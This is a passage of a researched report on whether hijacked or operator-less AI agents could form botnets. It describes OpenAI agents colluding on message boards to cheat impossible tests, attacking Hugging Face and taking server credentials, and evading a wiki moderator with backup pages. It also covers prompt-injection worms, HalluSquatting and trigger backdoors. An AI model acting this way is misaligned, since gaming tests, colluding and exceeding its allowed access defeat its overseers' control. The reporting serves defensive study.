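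Germany's botfrei relied on owners to remove the malware themselves, but German police later took part in the Emotet operation, which removed malware without asking the victims. A law that came into force in May 2021, a month after the Emotet uninstaller ran, lets the federal cybersecurity agency order large telecommunications companies to send removal commands for a named piece of malware to infected systems. The agency doesn't need a criminal case to use this power, so it could act against a worm like PlugX even if there were nobody to prosecute.

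### The case against removing malware without asking

The most obvious objection is that the owners have not agreed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called the Coreflood order "an extremely sketchy action to take", as Krebs on Security reported. Gary Warner, a security specialist, replied that owners could opt out. That safeguard is weak because owners can't opt out unless they know about the infection, and the FBI could not identify many of them. In the PlugX case, the government got permission to keep the operation secret until January 2025, about five months after it began, according to The Record. The FBI then had internet providers tell owners what it had done.

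A better reply is that the owners had not agreed to the malware either, and that asking them first often doesn't work. The Mirai trial suggests that emails achieve very little, and an infected computer can harm other people in the meantime. This argument is strongest for malware like PlugX, where anyone who obtains one address can take over the victims' machines. It is weaker for Sality, because its bots reject programs that lack the operator's signature. They would also reject a removal command for that reason, so police are most able to remove malware when leaving it is most dangerous.

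Removing the malware could also damage the computer. Coreflood's victims included about 20 hospitals and health-care companies, three airports and a police department, where a failed command could have had serious consequences. The Coreflood removals are encouraging, but the 24 victims involved had agreed to them and could presumably prepare. The FBI tested the PlugX commands beforehand and found that they did not interfere with the computers' normal functions. Most countries in the PlugX operation used the self-delete command, which left some flash drives infected, because the more thorough method carried more risk. Mozi's sender was much less careful. The update disabled a remote login service, which may have locked out some legitimate owners, and they have nobody to complain to because the sender is unknown.

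Removing the malware can also destroy evidence. If PlugX disappears from a company's machines overnight, the company may never learn that a foreign government had been copying its files. Notifying owners afterwards partly solves this, but only if they still have records to examine when the notice arrives.

Jurisdiction is the hardest problem to get around, because bots are in many countries and a court's authority usually stops at the border. The Coreflood order covered only computers in the United States. An internet address is a reasonable guide to a computer's location, but it can be wrong, for instance if the owner connects through a server abroad. Sekoia let each government decide whether to act, which limited the cleanup. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest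 in removing them, and 10 went ahead. The campaign sent removal commands to 5,539 addresses, while about 100,000 had been contacting the sinkhole every day.

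## Can AI agents coordinate when nobody directs them?

A botnet that has lost its operator, as Mozi did, can only repeat its old orders. AI agents can write new instructions for one another, sometimes without a person prompting them. In experiments, agents have settled on common rules that nobody chose for them. In 2026, two large groups of OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on tests. In one group, a few agents ended up directing hundreds of others.

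### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave a simple coordination problem to 24 agents running on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its own last five interactions, including its partners' choices, but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

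At first most pairs failed to match. Then one letter became more common and quickly replaced the rest. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed at about the same speed as groups of 24.

Most of this happens because agents tend to keep their letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. In a version of the game with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match in their first interaction and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. Suppose 12 of 24 agents use one letter and 4 use another. An agent using the first letter has an 11 in 23 chance of matching its partner, while an agent using the second has a 3 in 23 chance. Agents using the more popular letter match more often, so they keep it more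 often, and agents that fail to match are most likely to have met an agent using it.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. In one test, agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third interaction they chose M 56.3 percent of the time, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. Testing the agents one at a time, without any history, would not have revealed this bias.

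The researchers then took groups that had agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent is enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had agreed on. The 2 percent figure came from groups of 48, so it presumably means one committed agent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no committed agents were added. Ashery and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such tipping points by hijacking a few members of a group.

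However, much of the organisation was built into the game, which gave the agents partners, a list of choices and a reward for agreeing. The agents also had no work to divide among themselves.

### Working together on software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes harder tasks given to more recent models. In one, 45 agents received the same request to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They could talk on a forum but had no assigned roles. Some built tools, and they learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Together they found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Agents working separately, each with a fixed place to look, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

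About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been looking, so the threefold difference overstates the gain in efficiency. In the parts that both searched, the yield per token was similar. Coordination seems to have helped mainly by letting the agents move to wherever flaws were easiest to find. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group duplicated little of the separate agents' work.

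The agents did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups were only told to form teams, while others had a chief executive whose assignments the rest were to follow. Having a chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad either way. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and merged few of them. Agents running on newer models merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and merged their changes. The model evidently matters more than whether the group has a coordinator.

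Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When it removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In all these experiments, researchers let the agents communicate, but in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. On 7 and 8 July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways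 to cheat, and some noticed they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

On the evening of 8 July one of these agents posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating, report that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

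The agents wanted a passing score on an impossible task. Within hours they had found a way to work out their flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and reject them. Much of their work over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have just submitted their flags.

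About ten hours after the board started, an agent that the investigators call PHASEONE[big] arrived. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could do more work before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its chain of thought that it should delegate instead of owning everything. It divided the search for a general way to cheat into several lines of work and gave hundreds of assignments to specific agents. Many of those agents then delegated parts of their assignments to others.

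While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20 percent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 percent by 11 July, when other coordinators took over much of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. Nobody had given it authority over the other agents, but they generally did what it asked. It had the founder's notes and a long time left to run.

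These figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. Two agents that had not led the earlier projects, JAN183411 and LILY, became coordinators and assigned others to "lanes", or specialised parts of the attack. PHASEONE[big]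 also sent some assignments but did not lead.

Most agents joined without waiting for an order. The investigators used an AI classifier to look for the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined, during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
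| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, but the pattern fits what they saw elsewhere. The coordinators mostly steered agents that were already inclined to take part.

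### Rules, sacrifices and quarrels

So many agents were using the same files and servers that they needed ways to avoid interfering with each other. They began labelling messages STOP, or HOLD to ask others to leave something alone. They named "owners" for particular jobs and announced risky actions in advance so that anyone could VETO them.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only one agent was allowed to write to a shared store. An important file disappeared from the store while that agent was unresponsive. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the store's owner returned, it thanked its teammate and took back responsibility for the store.

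In other cases the rules had little effect. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another discovered that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and considered in its chain of thought whether the culprit was careless or hostile. Confident agents could also mislead others. One thought it had found a pattern in their machines' restarts and persuaded others to hurry their experiments before the next wave, which did not come when it predicted.

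New practices spread by imitation, though not always at the first attempt. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first, created one too, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of the day at least 19 had posted public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures showed only that two messages had the same author, so each agent had to decide whether to obey that author, unlike bots that receive a botnet operator's signed commands. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

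Some agents in the collaboration volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left, since they had less to lose. One early volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its machine and promised to report back, but it sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

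Recruiters could be pushy. When one agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already ruined its own chance of passing and that the results could help hundreds of others. In its chain of thought, the reluctant agent eventually decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

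These sacrifices were smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass anyway. An agent that still had something to lose was more careful. It had been the first to propose one kind of experiment and prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its work because it estimated that the risk to its own score outweighed the likely benefit. Even so, Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the others, and most agents shared their findings without asking for anything in return.

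The board also occasionally restrained its members. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the board for consent. Ethical objections stopped the plan. Another agent saw the attack on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and stayed out. But these were rare exceptions. Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it.

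It's hard to tell how much this organisation achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even in a very long run, partly because a lone agent can't run an experiment that ends its own run and then read the result. But the agents never found the general way to cheat that they were looking for during the period studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

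### Why the board went quiet

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had picked out as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. Activity on the board fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The investigators don't know why so many agents stopped together, but they suspect an outside process killed them. The agents came from two batches with different start times, and nothing in their messages suggested that they expected to run out of budget at the same time. However, the investigators did not check the ends of the agents' transcripts, and many transcripts were incomplete.

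We can't tell from this incident whether the network collapsed because it lost its coordinators, since a large share of the ordinary agents disappeared at the same time. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. Still, some stayed active. On 13 July another agent was coordinating work, and the agents turned back to OpenAI's own package server and obtained administrator credentials for it. A later set of agents then found the board and began signing messages, which they could have learned from what the first group had left there.

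### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already been communicating on other sites, including public wikis. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by a group of independent researchers on 4 September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts by agents on these wikis. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

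The agents were using the web to answer timed questions, usually five to a task. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then 65 seconds for the second question, which it could not see in advance. An agent that knew what was coming could therefore use the break to find the answer. Agents further ahead posted the questions and answers for those behind. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes one agent asking others to extend a list of US states in the order the questions covered them. Another warned that an agent's run would end when it answered the last question, so agents should post to the wiki before answering it.

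The agents were supposed to only read the web, but they found a way to post. Their first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, and their first successful post on DSEWiki was on 24 May. At first they mostly left lists of links, which a moderator cleaned up on 2 June (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began addressing one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

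The moderator, a human volunteer, kept deleting the agents' pages one by one, but the agents could make new ones much faster. On 19 June an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order. It created a backup page with a name beginning ZZZ and left a note telling others where to look if the original vanished.

The agents stopped editing the wiki on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited it the day before. The agents returned only for a brief burst of activity on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and shut the agents down. This is probably right, but the evidence is the timing, and the test might simply have finished. collusion.wiki is based only on the agents' public posts, not their chains of thought.

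Published accounts give several different figures for the incident, but most of them are compatible:

- The 18,000 posts cover all the wikis that the researchers first examined. About 17,000 were on DSEWiki, according to noze. News reports of "more than 15,000" edits give a lower bound for that one site.
- The posts carried about 3,700 different names, as reported in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. This is not a count of agents, because an agent could post under several names and two agents could choose the same one.
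- The period from the first attempted edit to the sudden stop was six weeks. Counting up to the last posts in July makes it seven and a half weeks, which some reports round up to two months.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite people familiar with the matter who said officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which in early September could mean July or August. Visits from OpenAI addresses began in June, but some employees may have seen the wiki well before senior staff heard about it.

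Before the research came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond in detail to a report it had not seen, and that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The spokesperson also denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI later confirmed the incident. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the system had not done what people intended, and said it was similar to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a framework for doing so. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

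Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, called OpenAI's silence a cover-up, partly because the company had answered a letter from members of Congress on 31 August without mentioning the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found signs of the agents on 12 websites besides DSEWiki. Volunteers were still finding more a day later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

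### How the agents found one another

The agents on DSEWiki had no obvious way to agree on a meeting place in advance. noze explains their choice as a focal point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who have to meet in a city but can't communicate will each go where they think the other is most likely to go. Copies of the same model should be unusually good at this, since each can use its own choice to predict the others'.

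Agents often make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same software project at once, 18 of them gave their branch (a working copy of the code) the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The researchers who found the wiki posts used this similarity in their search. Mowshowitz reports that they asked GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for such message boards, and Willison says they got ideas from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which listed early wikis among the possibilities.

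But this explains why the agents chose that kind of site better than it explains why they chose DSEWiki. There are many old wikis, and the agents used several. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the agents had "tried a variety of venues". If DSEWiki had been the one obvious place, they would not have needed the others. It seems more likely that the agents searched for usable sites separately, and that a site became more attractive when it already had messages on it.

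In the Hugging Face incident, the agents needed even less guesswork to find each other. They all used the same package server, and those with impossible tasks searched it for the same reason, so they came across each other's messages. It took them time to converge on one board. When an agent started what became the main board, it didn't know that another had already been active on the same server for about five hours.

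Training could explain why the agents chose a particular wiki. Willison suggests that the wiki task may have been part of the agents' training, which strengthens a model's successful behaviour. Agents that found answers on DSEWiki would have scored well, and later versions of the model might have started out inclined to go there. That would fit the slow start in May and the jump in June, but so would the launch of a much larger batch of agents on 16 June. The researchers don't know whether the task was for training or testing, and OpenAI had not confirmed Willison's idea when he proposed it.

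There is better evidence that the agents had learned a general habit of working together. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. One said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. This might explain why so many followed assignments from unfamiliar agents, since a request from another agent may have looked much like an instruction they were supposed to carry out.

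A naming similarity between the two incidents is weaker evidence of a link than it looks. Messages on the Hugging Face agents' board began with "zz", and Mowshowitz traces this custom to the ZZZ pages on the wiki. Wijk and colleagues have a simpler explanation. The agents' usual tool for reading the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message at the top, and the founder may have picked up the idea from an unrelated entry that began with the same letters. collusion.wiki also treats the two groups of agents as distinct.

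### Whether they would cooperate without a common goal

Both groups of OpenAI agents had strong reasons to share, because an answer or a trick that helped one agent could help many others, and there is no sign that one agent's pass reduced another's chances. This is probably the main reason the cooperation lasted. It doesn't explain why some agents helped others when they had nothing to gain themselves. A trained habit is a better explanation for that behavior.

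If common interests matter this much, agents with conflicting goals should find it harder to cooperate. Anthropic tested this by giving three copies of the same model access to one program and telling each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling it about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work.

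Anthropic ran 120 fights with each model, and how they ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not end within the four hours allowed. So agents running on the same model don't always cooperate, but some newer models can settle a conflict without human help.

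Agents that think alike can even make a shared problem worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not consult one another. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests more often. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### How hijacked agents would differ

The OpenAI agents were not hijacked. They misbehaved to score well on tasks that OpenAI, their owner, had given them. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody told them to cooperate on the message boards, but OpenAI had given them a common aim that made cooperation worthwhile. An agent hijacked through prompt injection may still be trying to do its owner's work as well as the hijacker's, and the two may conflict.

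OpenAI also supplied nearly everything else the agents needed. It launched them in large batches, paid for their computing and let some of them run for days. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single research model, and they shared a server. Hijacked agents would belong to many people and run on different models, with different tools and permissions. Many might run for only a few minutes at a time. Ashery and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models, and Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to behave less alike than those in its experiments.

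More varied agents would also know different things, and groups of agents can be poor at combining what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents on OpenAI's board had a similar problem. Hundreds of them worked for days assuming that the scorer would check how they had got their flags.

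Hijacked agents would probably find it harder than OpenAI's agents did to meet, trust one another and agree on what to do. An attacker could partly make up for this by planting the same goal and meeting place in every agent, but much of the network's coordination would then come from the attacker's instructions.

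## Have hijacked agents formed networks, and could one run without an operator?

Nobody seems to have documented a network of hijacked agents running without an operator. In demonstrations, hijacked agents have taken orders from a central server, and planted instructions have spread from one agent to another, but researchers set the goal each time. People also ran the criminal operations that security companies reported in 2026, most of which involved stealing access to a model rather than hijacking an agent.

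### Agents that take orders from a server

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, operated Agent Commander. The hijacked agents appeared on a control panel, where he could give each one a task in ordinary language. When he told an agent to open its owner's Outlook inbox and upload a screenshot, it worked out the steps itself. The operator of an ordinary botnet would have had to write a program for that.

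Embrace The Red predicts that attackers will lose precise control in exchange for this convenience, because an attack may work only some of the time and may change as it goes. It also advises owners against using a weaker model for an agent's routine checks to save money, since weaker models are easier to fool. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant and one of the three programs Rehberger hijacked, makes such checks every 30 minutes by default.

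In another case an agent did some of an operator's work. The security company Trend Micro obtained 200 logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, an agent made by Google, to control eight infected computers and move the command server to a new machine. Between 19 March and 21 April 2026 the agent suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. The files for running the whole operation came to about 5 kilobytes of text, so the criminal could quickly rebuild it after a takedown. The agent was not hijacked, since it was working for the person who launched it. But a network with no operator would need members that, unlike Storm's bots, could do such jobs.

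### Recruiting agents through names they get wrong

An attacker who hijacks agents by email has to find an address for each one. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied a way to make agents come to the attacker. When someone asks a coding agent to download a project by name, the agent has to fill in the rest of the address, including the project owner's name. The models they tested guessed the wrong owner for 92 percent of recent popular projects. Different models often made the same wrong guess, so an attacker who registered that address could expect visits from many agents. The researchers call this attack HalluSquatting, after typosquatting, which means registering a common misspelling of a website's address.

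They tried it on six coding tools and three personal assistants. The assistants had to install a skill, an add-on that gives an agent a new ability. A run counted as a success if the agent fetched the planted material and followed the instructions in it.

| Application | Runs per test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 | 65% |
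| GitHub Copilot Chat | 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 | 100% |

The ranges cover different models, software versions and planted tasks. The rates are rough because each test had only 10 or 20 runs. They also don't describe ordinary requests, because the attack depends on names that models tend to get wrong. They are still high enough to worry about, since one planted project could reach a great many agents.

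The researchers proposed the botnet in the paper's title as a possible use of their attack, but did not build it. They showed that planted text could make an agent run code on its owner's computer, which an attacker could use to install a remote-control program. Once the agent had installed it, an operator would control the program as in a fairly traditional botnet.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

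A network without an operator would need a way to replace the members it loses. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether hijacked agents could recruit others. They ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated test system, planted an instruction in one, and let it talk to another. The instruction contained a task and orders to save the instruction and pass it on.

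A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the instruction in a file that it read at startup, carried out the task after a restart, and then passed the instruction on during an ordinary conversation. This happened in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 percent for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for those on MiniMax-M2.5. It was 82 percent when the instruction arrived through a marketplace skill, 55 percent through a direct message and 51 percent through a web page.

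Against agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded in 54 percent of trials, and at least one of up to three attempts succeeded in 78 percent. Someone who tests an agent once and sees it refuse may therefore overrate its defences.

Some agents refused to carry out the task but still passed the instruction on. Zhang and colleagues compare them to people who carry a disease without symptoms. An owner who looked only for harmful actions would miss these agents. With Kimi-K2.5, 48 percent did the task after a restart, while 55 percent spread the instruction.

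The researchers also estimated how far the instruction might spread among OpenClaw's 40,000 or so active copies. They assumed that each hijacked agent meets five others per cycle, so with a 40 percent success rate it hijacks two. Owners clean some fraction *c* of the hijacked agents in each cycle, and a cleaned agent can be hijacked again. If *s* is the success rate, the share of agents hijacked eventually settles at

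*1 − [−ln(1 − c)] / ln(1 + 5s)*

With *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.05, this is about 95 percent. Even if owners cleaned half the hijacked agents every cycle, it would be 37 percent (1 − 0.69/1.10).

The model is useful for showing that occasional clean-up would not be enough, but I would not read the percentages as a forecast.

It assumes that every agent keeps meeting five others that might adopt the instruction, and that owners who clean an agent don't change its settings. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely in tests, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

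The hijacked agents also didn't form a network the way Sality's bots did. They passed the instruction to whoever shared a chat with them, but had no way to stay in contact afterwards. In one version, the task was to fetch new orders from a web address, which amounts to a command server. The other two versions needed no operator after the first message, but the agents could only repeat the same task.

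### A worm that runs its own model

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built something closer to a self-sufficient network. Their worm breaks into computers and starts its own agent on each, rather than hijacking other people's agents. The agents run on an open-weight model from 2025. Computers with a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU) run the model, and agents on weaker machines send their requests to those computers.

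The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Nobody helped it after launch. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

These targets were easy, because every machine had at least one deliberately planted weakness and none had software to detect or stop an attack. The worm also began with computing power from outside the network, which stood in for machines it had supposedly captured earlier. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can adapt its attack to different machines, but it provides little evidence of how the worm would fare against a company watching for it.

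An abandoned AI worm might outlast a conventional botnet by continuing to find new victims as earlier ones update their software. Mozi's abandoned bots were still trying the same old flaws in 2025, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm used public warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed in 2026, after its model's training data ended.

The agents cooperated too. They reserved targets so that two of them wouldn't attack the same machine, and shared the passwords they found. But the researchers had written this division of labour into the software, along with the goal of spreading. Unlike OpenAI's agents on their message board, these agents did not have to agree on either.

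### Who ran the cryptomining agent?

In October 2026, several news sites described an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to attack other computers and mine cryptocurrency. The agent had operators, though nobody has publicly identified them. Its instructions did include a "Skynet" mode, which sounds like a botnet with nobody in charge.

Priti More and Susmit Yenkar of the security company Symantec did the research, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. They set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. That summer the operators mistook it for a real one and sent it the agent's full instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet, and told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

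The operators still chose the agent's purpose. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work." The stolen model would do the planning, and the operators' own software would do the scanning and the break-ins.

It is unclear whether the agent ever worked. The decoy carried out none of the instructions, so the 100,000 steps are a limit the operators set, not a number the agent reached. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* that no break-in at a real target has been confirmed. The captured history contained three earlier attempts, all against a legal training site, and the agent found nothing it could use.

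The attacker used the exposed models as a stolen resource, and they did not join a network, although some coverage gives the impression that they did. A model server answers each request and has no continuing task of its own. If its owner closes it to the public, the attacker has to find another. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three other operators who used exposed models for attack tools or related work between March and May 2026.

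The internet company Akamai found a peer-to-peer network on servers that ran Ollama, a program for running open-weight AI models. Ordinary malware ran the network and mined cryptocurrency on the servers. The models had no part in running the network.

### Agents waiting for the same signal

Many hijacked agents could act at the same moment without forming a network. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns clone soldiers against the Jedi they serve.

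In Matsuoka's example, a company uses the same agent on its laptops and cloud systems. A popular add-on contains a hidden rule that does nothing for months. Then an ordinary-looking email arrives with the combination of ideas that triggers it. Agents with enough access delete the company's code and its backups. Agents that can only draft text may still pass the email to agents that can do more.

Somebody could put the hidden rule in a model or add-on before release, or plant it later in the agents' memory. Agents could also spread it among themselves. But if thousands of people install an add-on that contains it, their agents will all have the rule without ever having been in contact.

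Agents that share only a trigger can act at the same time, but they aren't coordinating, because they cannot take over from one that fails or tell the others that the backups are somewhere else. Storm's bots also acted on a shared signal when they computed the same keys from the date, but they used those keys to find a proxy that could give them new work.

The agents have no links for defenders to cut and no meeting place to close, so the methods that worked against peer-to-peer botnets would achieve little. But the agents can't warn each other or replace those that defenders clean, unless the rule can spread as well.

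Whether a hijack spreads can depend on how different kinds of agent interact. In an invented example, each hijacked email agent hijacks an average of 0.6 other email agents and 0.5 coding agents, and each hijacked coding agent hijacks 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email agents. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, because each agent hijacks fewer than one other of its own kind. When both kinds are present, each agent hijacks an average of 1.1 others, so the number of hijacked agents grows. Matsuoka's illustration gives a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 if owners isolate agents from outside messages and limit what the agents can save.

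Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went through every stage of the scenario. More broadly, there seems to be no public record of any network of hijacked agents running without an operator. Such a network might be hard to recognise, though, because hijacked agents work through their owners' accounts and ordinary tools. More than three months passed between the first posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEWiki and the first public report of them.

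### Would hijacked agents stay together like bots?

An abandoned peer-to-peer botnet can last for years because its bots keep each other's addresses, run identical programs and cost almost nothing to operate. If an attacker planted an instruction in thousands of AI agents and then disappeared, the hijacked agents would find most of these conditions harder to meet.

Finding one another is probably the easiest part. Many agents already take part in chat groups and forums, so they could meet there without accepting incoming connections. Most bots couldn't accept such connections, which kept them dependent on super peers. OpenAI's agents found meeting places that nobody had chosen for them, though it helped that most were copies of the same model. But each chat group or forum has an owner who can delete the messages, while nobody outside a peer-to-peer botnet has that kind of control over its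 peer lists.

Hijacked agents would have more trouble than bots in telling members from impostors. Defenders could infiltrate botnets, but they usually couldn't give orders without the operator's signing key. An agent hijacked through prompt injection has already followed a stranger's instructions, so it may also follow those of a defender or a rival criminal. Agents can check signatures, but they may forget to or be talked out of it, whereas a bot's program checks every time.

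Signatures also create a problem for a network that, unlike an ordinary botnet, has no operator to set its goal. If the only person with the key has gone, nobody can issue new orders, and the network keeps its original goal, as Mozi does. Letting every member issue orders would allow a single captured or confused agent to change the goal for the rest.

Even without interference, the goal may change as agents pass it on. Bots send exact copies of a program, but agents often reword messages. When Zhang and colleagues' agents passed the planted instruction on directly, commands gradually turned into suggestions. Chains that could have reached five agents reached three on average. Each step succeeded 74 percent of the time. At that rate, only 22 percent of chains would complete five steps and 5 percent would complete ten.

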